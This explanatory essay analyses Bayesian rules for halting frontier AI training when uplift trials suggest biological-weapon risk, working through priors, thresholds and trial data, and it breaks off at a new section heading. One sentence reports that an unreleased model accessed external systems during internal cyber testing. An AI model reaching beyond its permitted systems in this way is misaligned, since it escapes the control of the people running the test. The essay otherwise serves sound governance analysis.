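# Bayesian halt rules for AI training and the choice of priors among rival states

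## What is a Bayesian halt rule?

A Bayesian halt rule is a proposed way of deciding when the training of an advanced AI model must stop. The parties to an agreement choose in advance a danger, such as giving untrained people real help with a biological weapon, and a threshold probability. They test the model, combine the results with earlier evidence, and calculate how probable it is that the model poses the danger. If that probability exceeds the threshold, training stops. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' theorem, an eighteenth-century formula for revising a probability using new evidence.

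No known government policy, treaty draft or company framework contains a rule of this form, but its parts already exist. Researchers run randomized trials of AI help in biology laboratories, and some authors want the US and China to agree beforehand on the signs that would stop training. The hard part is the prior, the belief held before the test, which a Bayesian calculation needs. Two rival states with different priors can look at the same result and reach opposite verdicts.

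### Halts, triggers and uplift

A conditional halt lets training continue until a specified event occurs. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes one under which the two states would negotiate when to brake and leave the general speed of AI out of the talks. They would agree on warning signs, including sharp movement toward dangerous biological capabilities. If those signs showed a capability developing faster than the safeguards against it, specified development steps would slow or pause. Wagman thinks this is more realistic than a permanent speed limit because the two sides need to agree only about catastrophe.

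Public health officials already use triggers. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, recalls a night in 2023 when the bird flu virus H5N1 had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. Panjabi advised against briefing the president at once, because the team had defined an emergency beforehand as sustained transmission between people. Panjabi argues that nobody has yet applied this discipline to AI and biology. Panjabi's proposed triggers for AI lead to measures such as stricter screening of DNA orders, but none leads to a halt in training.

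One reason to halt training, and not only the release of a finished model, is that once a dangerous model exists, someone has to control every use of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty draft, argues that controls on use would be more invasive than controls on training. But halting training makes timing difficult for any rule that relies on experiments with people, because the experiments need a working model. Testers would have to use an intermediate version or the previous model, and the halt would stop any later training.

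Help with biological or chemical weapons is a natural candidate for the trigger. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains if a small private group can make a pathogen, and experimenters can partly measure the skill involved. Panjabi distinguishes a model that can write a research protocol from a person who can carry it out. That person still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and has to know what to do when an experiment fails. If an AI model could supply the know-how, many more people would be able to try.

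Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI changes neither the difficulty of using them nor the reasons not to. If this is right, a trigger based on making a weapon would measure a step that is not the main obstacle. Lewis also doubts that China sees the risk in a way that would lead it to pause development.

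The quantity to measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other public tools. An uplift trial assigns people at random to work with or without the model and compares their success. If 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the risk ratio is 30% divided by 20%, or 1.5. A risk ratio of 1 means no uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial on laboratory work of this kind, which had 153 participants.

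States would need to agree even on the word "uplift", or two of them could sign a text about it and then measure different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses: the research organization RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI safety institute looks at harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out, and OpenAI has used the term for differences between versions of a model.

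### A test on 100 imagined models

Suppose there are 100 AI models and 10 of them are dangerous. A test flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Run on all 100, it flags 8 of the 10 dangerous models and 9 of the 90 safe ones. That makes 17 flags, 8 of them correct. If all we know about a model is that it came from this group and the test flagged it, the probability that it is dangerous is 8 in 17, or about 47%.

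If 40 of the 100 models are dangerous instead of 10, the same test flags 32 of them and 6 of the 60 safe ones. Of those 38 flags, 32 are right, so the probability that a flagged model is dangerous is 84%.

| Dangerous models among the 100 | Dangerous and flagged | Safe and flagged | Probability that a flagged model is dangerous | Probability that an unflagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
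| 10 | 8 | 9 | 47% | 2% |
| 40 | 32 | 6 | 84% | 13% |

The prior is the share of dangerous models before the test, 10% or 40%. The likelihood is the probability of the observed result, which is 80% if the model is dangerous and 10% if it is safe. Combining the two gives the posterior, the probability that the model is dangerous given the result, which is 47% with the 10% prior and 84% with the 40% prior.

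Suppose two states agree to halt training when the posterior passes 80%. After a test flags the model, a state with a prior of 10% keeps training and a state with a prior of 40% stops, though both have calculated correctly. Lowering the threshold to 10% doesn't remove the dispute. Both states now stop after a flag, but they disagree after a clean result. The first state's posterior falls to 2% and it keeps training, while the second's falls only to 13%, so it halts training on a model that passed its test.

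With enough good data, the prior hardly matters. Suppose the tests can be repeated, with errors that are independent from one round to the next, and 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Two flags in a row will pick out 64 dangerous models and 9 safe ones, so even the state that started with a 10% probability of danger ends up at 88%. The dispute is about decisions that someone has to make while there is little data.

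The example stipulates how many of the 100 models are dangerous, and anyone could check the count. A real halt decision is harder because it concerns one new model, with no such group to count. The prior is then a judgment, which may be based on earlier trials, expert opinion or very little.

### The rule in symbols

Uplift comes in degrees, so a real analysis replaces "dangerous or safe" with a whole range of possible risk ratios. The prior gives a probability to each possible size of uplift before anyone sees the trial's results. The likelihood says how probable those results would be under each size. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two and rescales the products so that they sum to 1:

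posterior(RR) ∝ prior(RR) × likelihood(data | RR)

Here RR is the risk ratio, the upright bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". A halt rule is a rule, fixed in advance, that says which result stops training. The Bayesian version reads:

halt if Pr(RR > a | data) > c

Under a Bayesian halt rule, training stops if the posterior probability that uplift exceeds a is greater than c. The effect threshold a is the smallest uplift that counts as dangerous, and the probability threshold c is how sure one must be before stopping. With a = 2 and c = 0.2, training stops once there is more than a 20% chance that the model more than doubles novices' success rate. A government that fears a missed danger more than a needless halt will want a low c.

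The US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) gives a small example of the same calculation. After one serious side effect among ten patients, the probability that the true rate of such effects exceeds 40% falls from 0.38 to 0.04.

Analysts often summarize a posterior with a credible interval. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with posterior probability 0.95. If the interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end, and its upper end is exactly a, then the posterior probability of dangerous uplift is 2.5%, and the halt rule stops training only if c is lower than that.

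A significance test, the more familiar method, uses no prior. It gives the p-value, which is how often a trial would produce results at least as striking as those observed if there were no uplift. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. In the imagined test, a safe model has a 10% chance of being flagged, so the p-value of a flag is 0.10 whether 10 or 40 of the models are dangerous. The chance that a flagged model is safe is 53% in the first group and 16% in the second, but people often misread the p-value as meaning that this chance is 10%.

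A significance test appeals to rival states because its result doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, but its conventions favor continuing training. *Principles and Guidelines* sets the threshold for novel causal claims at 0.005, ten times stricter than usual. That makes sense for limiting false discoveries in science, but as a halt rule it would let training continue after nearly every small trial, because a small trial can rarely meet that threshold even when the uplift is real.

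### Why it attracts and why it worries

Uplift trials are small and slow. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues worked for eight weeks, and so few completed the tasks that the comparison had little chance of detecting a real difference. Experimenters also cannot ethically ask novices to build a weapon, so trials use harmless stand-in tasks, which measure the ability to build one only indirectly. A government with one inconclusive trial and a model already in training will want to use whatever else it knows, including results from older trials and tests without human participants. A Bayesian analysis can formally include that evidence. The FDA notes that good prior information can sometimes allow a new trial to be smaller or shorter.

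The prior matters so much because of this same lack of evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean test result should change anyone's beliefs. The tests put prompts to a model and involve no human trainees, but the same logic applies. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, and the model's true rate of harmful answers is either 1 in 1,000 or half that, the clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. Someone who gave the higher rate a 10% probability before the test ends at about 8%, and someone who began at 40% ends at 34%, so the gap between them shrinks only from 30 percentage points to about 26.

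The states also have to choose a prior. The FDA asks a company to agree on the prior with the agency before a trial starts, but no agency has authority over both the US and China. A state that wants to keep training has a reason to favor a skeptical prior, which expects little or no uplift, while a state that is behind in the race may prefer an enthusiastic prior, which expects a lot. Lewis says that in conventional arms talks China took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons and left out Chinese ones. A prior could be slanted in the same way, and outsiders would find the slant much harder to spot than in a list of tanks.

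### Has anyone adopted one?

Governments have not come close to agreeing on a halt rule. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed at their September 2026 summit to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November their leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither report mentions a condition for halting training. Inside the US, six companies signed a White House accord on September 29, which Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. Panjabi objects that the accord leaves the companies largely free to judge when a risk is serious enough to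 act on.

Most treaty proposals use a different trigger, the amount of computing power used in training. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes a cap on that amount, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) designs a "pause button" around one. Computing power is easy to measure, which matters a great deal when states distrust each other, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it a very imperfect proxy for risk. That paper prefers thresholds on what a model can do, and it warns that thresholds on estimated risk were not yet reliable enough to decide anything alone. A Bayesian halt rule combines these last two kinds of threshold, with a capability threshold in (a) and a probability in (c).

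The proposal closest in spirit to a Bayesian halt rule is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes how models above a compute threshold would undergo audits, and a network of public safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A companion post, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, suggests a probability threshold for unacceptable risk, a 0.002% chance per year of losing control of the model, borrowed from nuclear reactor safety. But this threshold concerns loss of control, and a probability that small would be very hard to estimate from any trial.

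Companies have thresholds too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not just at release, once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI wrote that test results and expert opinion meant it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. That wording sets a very low bar for concern but includes no probability or prior that an outsider could check.

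Anthropic's rules emphasize protections rather than halts. When a model reaches the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits to protections such as filters, access controls and security, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons of this kind in May, which a company can do alone, unlike a party to a treaty. Its chief executive, Amodei, now wants the whole industry to slow down, but he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Other developers promise to pause in the worst case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one such promise for lacking an explicit threshold for when the pause begins.

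The proposals closest to a Bayesian halt rule are in research papers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes setting thresholds for AI-enabled cyberattacks with Bayesian networks, which link many uncertain quantities in one model. Kaur goes further and derives a threshold for deploying a model from the prior odds of danger and how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. This rule applies to releasing a model rather than halting its training, and it takes the prior odds as given.

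## How does a posterior threshold turn a trial result into a halt?

To decide whether a trial result triggers a halt, someone has to choose the outcome that counts, calculate the probability that uplift on that outcome exceeds a, and compare this probability with c. The trial by Hong and colleagues provides real data for this calculation, and its results fall above or below a plausible threshold depending on which outcome is chosen.

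### What the trial found

Between June and August 2025, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five harmless tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus. The trial ran over 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of the novices to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

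The trial's primary endpoint, the main outcome the researchers had named in advance, was success on all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, and its 95% confidence interval, the non-Bayesian counterpart of a credible interval, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data therefore fit a model that cuts novices' success by three quarters about as well as one that multiplies it by two and a half.

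A trial's power is its chance of producing a significant result when the effect is real. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them, which would have given a power of 90% with about 75 people per group. The tasks proved much harder than they or outside forecasters had expected. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the researchers put the power at about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. Because an odds ratio compares odds instead of rates, an odds ratio of 2 here means that about 12% of people with models succeed, a risk ratio of about 1.9. The trial therefore had an almost two in three chance of failing to detect a model that nearly doubled novices' success rate.

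The models looked more useful on other measures. In cell culture, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who came to nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). The group with models was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But people who used the models more did not do significantly better, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

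Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers also ran a pooled analysis of all five. They used a hierarchical model, which estimates a separate effect for each task but pulls the estimates toward a shared average, most strongly for tasks with little data. It also accounts for differences in skill between participants. The model gives a risk ratio of 1.42 for a hypothetical "typical" task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some uplift. This analysis was not part of the original plan. The researchers tried four versions and kept the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting.

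The trial tested models from mid-2025, which newer ones have long since overtaken, so its result is out of date for any model in training today. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, since better models, better tools and more practiced users could all increase uplift. The trial is still the best available example of the kind of evidence a halt rule would have to use.

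### From an interval to a probability

Suppose a rule halts training if the probability that the risk ratio exceeds 2 is above 10%. In the notation of the previous section, a is 2 and c is 0.10. No government or company has proposed these numbers. They are round figures for a state that doesn't want to run more than a 10% chance that novices' success more than doubles.

Halving and doubling a risk are equally large changes, but a risk ratio of 0.5 is much closer to 1 than a ratio of 2 is. Taking natural logarithms makes the two changes symmetric, with halving at −0.69, no uplift at 0 and doubling at +0.69. On the log scale, the uncertainty about the risk ratio also roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), which is described by its mean and its standard deviation, a measure of spread.

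Anyone can recover both from a published interval. The pooled interval of 0.74 to 2.62 becomes −0.30 to 0.96 on the log scale. Its midpoint is 0.33. A 95% interval on a normal curve is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is 1.26 divided by 3.92, or 0.32. The same steps for the primary endpoint give a mean of −0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.61. The probability of a risk ratio above 2 is then the area of the curve to the right of 0.69:

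Pr(RR > 2) = 1 − Φ((0.69 − mean) / standard deviation)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. For the pooled result, 0.69 is 1.13 standard deviations above the mean, so the probability is about 13%. For the primary endpoint, 0.69 is 1.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the probability is about 6.5%.

Training halts if the rule uses the pooled result and continues if it uses the primary endpoint. Both calculations use the same participants, thresholds and prior, so two states could reach opposite verdicts even if they agreed on the prior.

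Both cases use a flat prior, which gives equal weight to every value of the log risk ratio, so the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood. This is a strong assumption, even though it sounds neutral, because it makes a hundredfold uplift as plausible in advance as a small one. Skeptical and enthusiastic priors would change both probabilities.

The calculation for the pooled result is also approximate because Hong and colleagues had already put weak priors into their model to keep its estimates within a reasonable range. Their interval therefore describes a posterior, not a pure likelihood. This seems to have little effect on the normal summary, which implies an 85% probability of some uplift, close to the 85.5% they report.

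The same arithmetic works for every outcome in the trial:

| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Probability that RR exceeds 2 | Verdict at c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as counted | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 6.5% | Continue |
| All three core tasks, pooled model | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) | 7% | Continue |
| Hypothetical typical task, pooled model | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | 13% | Halt |
| Cell culture alone | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | under 0.1% | Continue |
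| Molecular cloning alone | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.7% | Continue |
| Virus production alone | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 25% | Halt |
| RNA quantification alone | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 33% | Halt |

Even the pooled model triggers the rule only for a further task that nobody attempted, not for the core tasks that the participants did attempt. A state that wants to continue can say that a halt should rest on what people did in the laboratory. Its rival can answer that nobody in the trial made a weapon, so the rule should use a prediction for a new task. Both arguments are reasonable, so the parties would have to agree before the trial on which outcome the rule uses.

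The researchers fixed the primary endpoint in advance, but it rests on nine successes. The pooled analysis uses far more of the data, but they chose it afterward. A treaty could get both advantages by writing the pooled model into the protocol before the first session. It would also need a procedure for amendments. Hong and colleagues relaxed the success criterion for one task after the trial had ended, because practical limits had made the original too strict. They did this before anyone doing the analysis knew who had used the models. That is good enough among colleagues, but rival states might not believe that the analysts didn't know.

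More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so the risk ratio could not have passed 1.81 even if everyone with a model had succeeded. A rule that requires a risk ratio of 2 therefore can't halt training based on a task this easy. For such tasks the parties would need a different measure, such as the difference between the two success rates.

The decision also depends on the value of a. If a is 1.5, the probabilities are 41% for the typical task and 15% for the primary endpoint, and both results halt training. If a is 3, both probabilities are about 1% and neither result halts training. The two outcomes lead to different decisions only when a is between roughly 1.7 and 2.1, so the disagreement in the example depends partly on the choice of a round number for a.

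### How often the rule would be wrong

In virus production and RNA quantification, the best estimate of the risk ratio is about 1.5 or 1.6, below the danger level of 2. The rule still halts training because the estimates are so imprecise that a ratio above 2 remains quite possible. When the estimate is below a and c is low, more noise makes a halt more likely. If the pooled estimate stayed the same but its standard deviation fell to 0.23, which would take about twice as much information, the probability of a ratio above 2 would drop from 13% to about 6% and training would continue.

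At the precision of the primary endpoint, the rule halts training whenever the observed risk ratio is above about 0.92, which includes some trials in which people with models did slightly worse than people without. One student's result could also decide whether a country may go on training its best model. If one more person with a model had finished the core tasks, making it five in each group, the risk ratio would have been 0.99, the probability of a doubling would have been 12%, and the rule would have required a halt.

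Over many such trials, the rule would stop 90% of models that truly double novices' success, but it would also stop 56% of models that give no uplift. A significance test on the same data would raise a false alarm in at most 5% of trials of a harmless model, but it would miss most models that nearly double success.

Only more data can reduce both errors at once. With a standard deviation of 0.32, as in the pooled analysis, the rule halts above an observed risk ratio of 1.33 and stops 19% of harmless models. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeds, a trial would need about 390 people per group, five times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to stop 90% of models that double success and clear 90% of harmless ones. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, about 110 per group would be enough. Experimenters could raise the success rate by choosing easier tasks, but they would then be measuring something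 further from the danger. These figures are rough because the normal approximation is poor when only a handful of people succeed.

Under a low c and a flat prior, a developer that believes its model is harmless should therefore want the largest trial possible, and a state that wants a rival's training stopped should want a small one. A rule that left the trial's size open would invite disputes over it. The parties could specify a minimum number of participants, but a minimum precision would be better, because the precision a given number provides depends on the success rate, which nobody knows beforehand.

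### Setting c from the costs of error

Why should c be 10% and not 5% or 50%? The answer depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the posterior probability that uplift is dangerous. Let N be the cost of a needless halt, one that stops a harmless model, and M the cost of a missed danger. A halt is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × N. Continuing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × M. Halting is the cheaper choice when

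p × M > (1 − p) × N

and this rearranges to

p > N / (N + M)

The right-hand side is c, which depends only on how bad a missed danger is relative to a needless halt, so nobody has to put a dollar value on a pandemic. If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a needless halt, c is 1/10, or 10%. If a needless halt is nine times as bad, c is 90%, and if the two are equally bad, c is 50%.

Suppose two states agree on the trial, the outcome and the prior, so they share the 13% posterior from the pooled analysis. A state that considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a needless halt will halt, while a state with the opposite view will continue. Because they disagree about what they stand to lose, more data about the model's present uplift would resolve the dispute only if it moved the posterior past one state's threshold.

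At a posterior of 13%, halting and continuing break even when a missed danger is about 7 times as bad as a needless halt. At the primary endpoint's posterior of 6.5%, they break even at about 14 times. A state that puts the ratio below 7 would continue under either outcome, and one that puts it above 14 would halt under either. The treaty's choice of outcome therefore matters only to states in between.

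A state's losses from a halt also depend on what the halt involves. A halt that lasts only until a second trial clears the model does a state much less damage than a permanent one, so it justifies a lower c. A state that halts alone may lose its lead, and its halt prevents less harm if its rival goes on to train an equally dangerous model. A joint halt reduces both problems, so a state should accept a lower c in a joint agreement than it would use when halting alone, which is one of the better arguments for having an agreement.

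The derivation treats every uplift above *a* as equally bad, so a risk ratio of 2.1 counts the same as one of 20. A more careful version would assign a greater loss to larger uplifts and average that loss over the whole posterior. The far right of the curve would then have much more influence, and that is where a small trial provides the least information and the prior matters most.

There is a complication for negotiators. In the simple case of the last section, where a model is either dangerous or safe, the rule amounts to halting when

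prior odds × likelihood ratio × (M / N) > 1

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. Doubling the prior odds of danger has the same effect on the verdict as doubling M. A state that doesn't get the c it wants can therefore make up for it by insisting on a different prior, so an agreement on c alone would constrain states very little.

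### Three ways of choosing the thresholds in drug trials

The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) says that a Bayesian trial will usually count as a success if Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the size of the drug's benefit, a is the benefit it must exceed, and c is the probability required. The halt rule uses the same formula, but a drug company wants to pass the threshold and carries the burden of proof, while an AI developer hopes to stay below it.

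The most conservative of the draft's three methods is to choose a and c so that the rule rarely gives a false positive. For a drug that has to beat a comparison treatment, the agency sets a at no effect and chooses c to keep the chance of a false positive at or below 2.5%. With a flat prior and a normal likelihood, that c is 97.5%. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the probability of any uplift is 85.5% in the pooled analysis and about 35% for the primary endpoint. Both are below 97.5%, so training would continue under either analysis.

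The result changes if the developer has to prove safety. Drug trials use a similar standard when they test for non-inferiority, which means showing that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a fixed margin. A halt rule of this kind would let training continue only if the probability of a risk ratio below 2 were at least 97.5%. That probability is 87% in the pooled analysis and 93.5% for the primary endpoint, so training would stop in both cases. The decision therefore depends more here on who carries the burden of proof than on which outcome the rule uses.

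The draft's next option is to interpret the posterior directly. If the probability of benefit is 98%, there is a 2% chance that the drug doesn't work, and the agency and the company consider whether that is small enough in that case. This is the most natural way to explain a halt rule to a president or a parliament. But the FDA reserves it for priors that accurately summarize what people knew before the trial, and it calls for particular care when the prior includes outside data. Rival states disagree about whether a prior meets that description.

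The third method, described on the previous pages, minimizes expected loss. Under the draft, the loss can include the harm of approving a useless drug, the harm of rejecting a good one, and factors such as the seriousness of the disease. Of the three methods, this one suits a halt rule best because it makes each state's view of the losses visible and open to bargaining. The FDA's task is easier, though, because it has only one set of losses to weigh, those of the American public, and it makes the final decision.

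The draft also calls for a stated criterion at every point where a trial might end early. A halt rule would need the same, because developers test several versions of a model during training and each new test is another chance of a needless halt.

### A significance rule in use at Amazon

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Amazon tested an unreleased model against the company's own thresholds. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The 527 participants, all non-experts, wrote plans for attacks in fictional scenarios, and nobody carried out any part of them. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones a model had helped with.

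The study first compared people who planned with the model from the start with people who had only a search engine. A second comparison looked at people who planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. The company counts uplift as material if, on at least one measure, both comparisons are statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures tested, and both show a gain of at least 10% of the scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard. In the chemical domain, the model helped people revise the operational side of their plans, but this did not count because the first comparison did not show a matching gain.

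The 10% requirement corresponds to *a*, but it applies to the observed gain, while a Bayesian rule applies to the true gain. With a flat prior and symmetrical error, an observed gain of exactly 10% means that the true gain is as likely to be above 10% as below it, so this part of Amazon's rule is equivalent to a *c* of about 50%. Requiring significance in both comparisons can only make the rule harder to trigger on any one measure, while testing many measures makes it easier to trigger. On balance, the rule looks suited to someone who thinks a missed danger is about as bad as a false alarm, which is hard to defend for weapons meant to cause mass casualties.

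A small trial makes significance harder to reach, which favors the model under Amazon's rule, but it favors a halt under a rule with a low c. Amazon deserves credit for running one of the largest studies of this kind, but a less scrupulous company could satisfy the same rule by recruiting fewer people.

Gupta and colleagues report further criteria, one of which is already no longer useful. A model meets it if experts rate at least 10% of its instruction as equal to an expert's. The model they tested met it in all four domains, with figures ranging from 19% in the biological domain to 69% in the chemical one, and the paper now treats expert-level instruction as a baseline capability. A treaty with fixed thresholds would have the same problem within a year or two and would need a way to revise them.

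Under the rule, the radiological result triggered repairs before release but did not stop any training. Amazon added training examples aimed at the problem, updated its content filters and tested again, and the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Such repairs cost a company far less than a halt.

### Safeguards when nobody can rule out the danger

Anthropic instead asks whether it can rule the danger out. In 2025 it could not do so for Claude Opus 4, according to the model's *System card*, and it released the model under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. Part of the evidence was a trial in which people planned how to acquire bioweapons. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to draft a plan, with or without the model. It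 lists no such trial for the other six companies.

A trial that small can hardly ever rule anything out. Suppose its outcome had been success or failure, and 2 of 10 people had succeeded in each group. The observed risk ratio would be exactly 1, but with a flat prior the probability that the true ratio exceeds 2 would still be about 22%. A company that adds safeguards whenever it cannot exclude danger is in effect using a very low c, and with evidence like this it will nearly always add them.

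Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, follows the same logic. Its lower threshold, CB-1, concerns significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training. The card says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold. Earlier models were "conservatively treated" as passing, and the new one gets the same protections because it is generally more capable. The evidence is suggestive but mixed. The model scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions on which experts averaged 0.22. Two of three chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it zero.

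Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. It still restricts access to some advanced biology, as it did for Claude Mythos 5. In June it called its finding that Mythos 5 fell short "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and it thought that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic gives no probability for any of these judgments, so outsiders can see that it acts on less than certainty but can't tell whether it acts at a 5% or a 40% probability that a model has reached the threshold.

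The company also appears to be moving away from sharp thresholds. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a set of unofficial notes on an earlier system card, says that the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. This may well lead to better decisions inside one company, but it is worse for a treaty, because a rival can only decide whether to trust an overall assessment, not check it as it could check a number against a threshold.

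Some of this vagueness is avoidable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered these conditions beforehand. The standard was written mainly for automated tests, but developers running an uplift trial need to state the same things. If no possible result would have cleared the model, the developer had decided on safeguards before the trial began, and the trial could not have changed that decision.

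A low c makes sense for safeguards because imposing them needlessly does far less harm than needlessly halting a frontier training run. This makes N small in the formula, and c is small as a result. A government could therefore require safeguards at a probability at which it would refuse to halt, without being inconsistent. The system card reflects similar reasoning when it says that, once the protections for a threshold are in place, Anthropic may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed it and may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

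A treaty could therefore set two probability thresholds for the same danger, say 5% for mandatory safeguards and 30% for a halt. The primary endpoint, at 6.5%, and the pooled result, at 13%, would then both require safeguards but not a halt, so the choice between them would no longer change the verdict in this case.

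## How far do skeptical and enthusiastic priors change the verdict?

The pooled analysis gives a 13% probability of dangerous uplift under a flat prior, but no informed government would hold a flat prior. Each state would bring its own, which would raise or lower that probability. Medical statisticians have a standard pair of priors for this situation, one skeptical and one enthusiastic. The skeptical prior lowers the probability to about 3%, and the enthusiastic prior raises it to about 18%. A rule with a 10% threshold would therefore let training continue under the skeptical prior and stop it under the enthusiastic one.

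### Two imaginary readers of a drug trial

People who monitor a medical trial have to decide when the results so far justify ending it. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, describes a painful case, a trial that compared conventional treatment with a new one, ECMO, in newborns with a life-threatening lung condition. In ECMO, a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In the first phase, 6 of the 10 babies on conventional treatment and all 9 on ECMO survived.

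Kass and Greenhouse (1989), in *Comment*, used this trial to argue that doctors may ethically leave a patient's treatment to chance as long as a "cautious reasonable skeptic" would not yet prefer either treatment. The skeptic can be hypothetical. The investigators write down the beliefs that would leave someone undecided, and the trial is unethical if no reasonable person could hold them.

Kass and Greenhouse gave their skeptic a 50% prior probability that ECMO was better. Under the priors they thought most suitable, the results for the 19 babies raised that probability to about 95%. They also imagined a skeptic "of two minds", with one prior that leaned toward ECMO and another that gave a 75% probability that ECMO was worse. Even in the least favorable version of the second prior, the data raised the probability that ECMO was better to 67%. Kass and Greenhouse concluded that the evidence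 was probably enough to stop randomizing.

*Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) bases a stopping rule on a skeptical prior and an enthusiastic prior, each representing "an adversary who will need to be disillusioned by the data". If the results suggest that a treatment works, the monitors ask whether those results would persuade a skeptic, and if they suggest that it doesn't, whether they would persuade an enthusiast.

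A British trial of misonidazole, a drug meant to strengthen radiotherapy, passed the enthusiast's test for stopping. The drug damaged patients' nerves, so doctors wanted a large benefit in return, an increase in two-year tumor control from 25% to 40% of patients. An enthusiast would have given this about a 44% probability before the trial, but only 1.6% by the third interim analysis. The organizers stopped the trial at that point, although they had not used Bayesian methods.

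A bowel cancer trial of levamisole with fluorouracil was harder to judge. After the interim results, even a skeptic would have given only a 1.5% probability that the treatment did no good. But doctors also wanted it to cut the death rate by at least a quarter, to justify its side effects and cost. The skeptic would have given that a 35% probability, and the enthusiast 74%. Spiegelhalter and colleagues thought the trial might reasonably have continued, and noted that European doctors had not adopted the treatment. Joseph Pater, a Canadian researcher, objected in the published discussion that the trial was a check on an earlier positive study, and that North Americans who knew this rightly gave it more credit. European and North American doctors had the same data and no strategic rivalry, but they still disagreed, partly because they saw the earlier research differently.

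### When the effect is a danger

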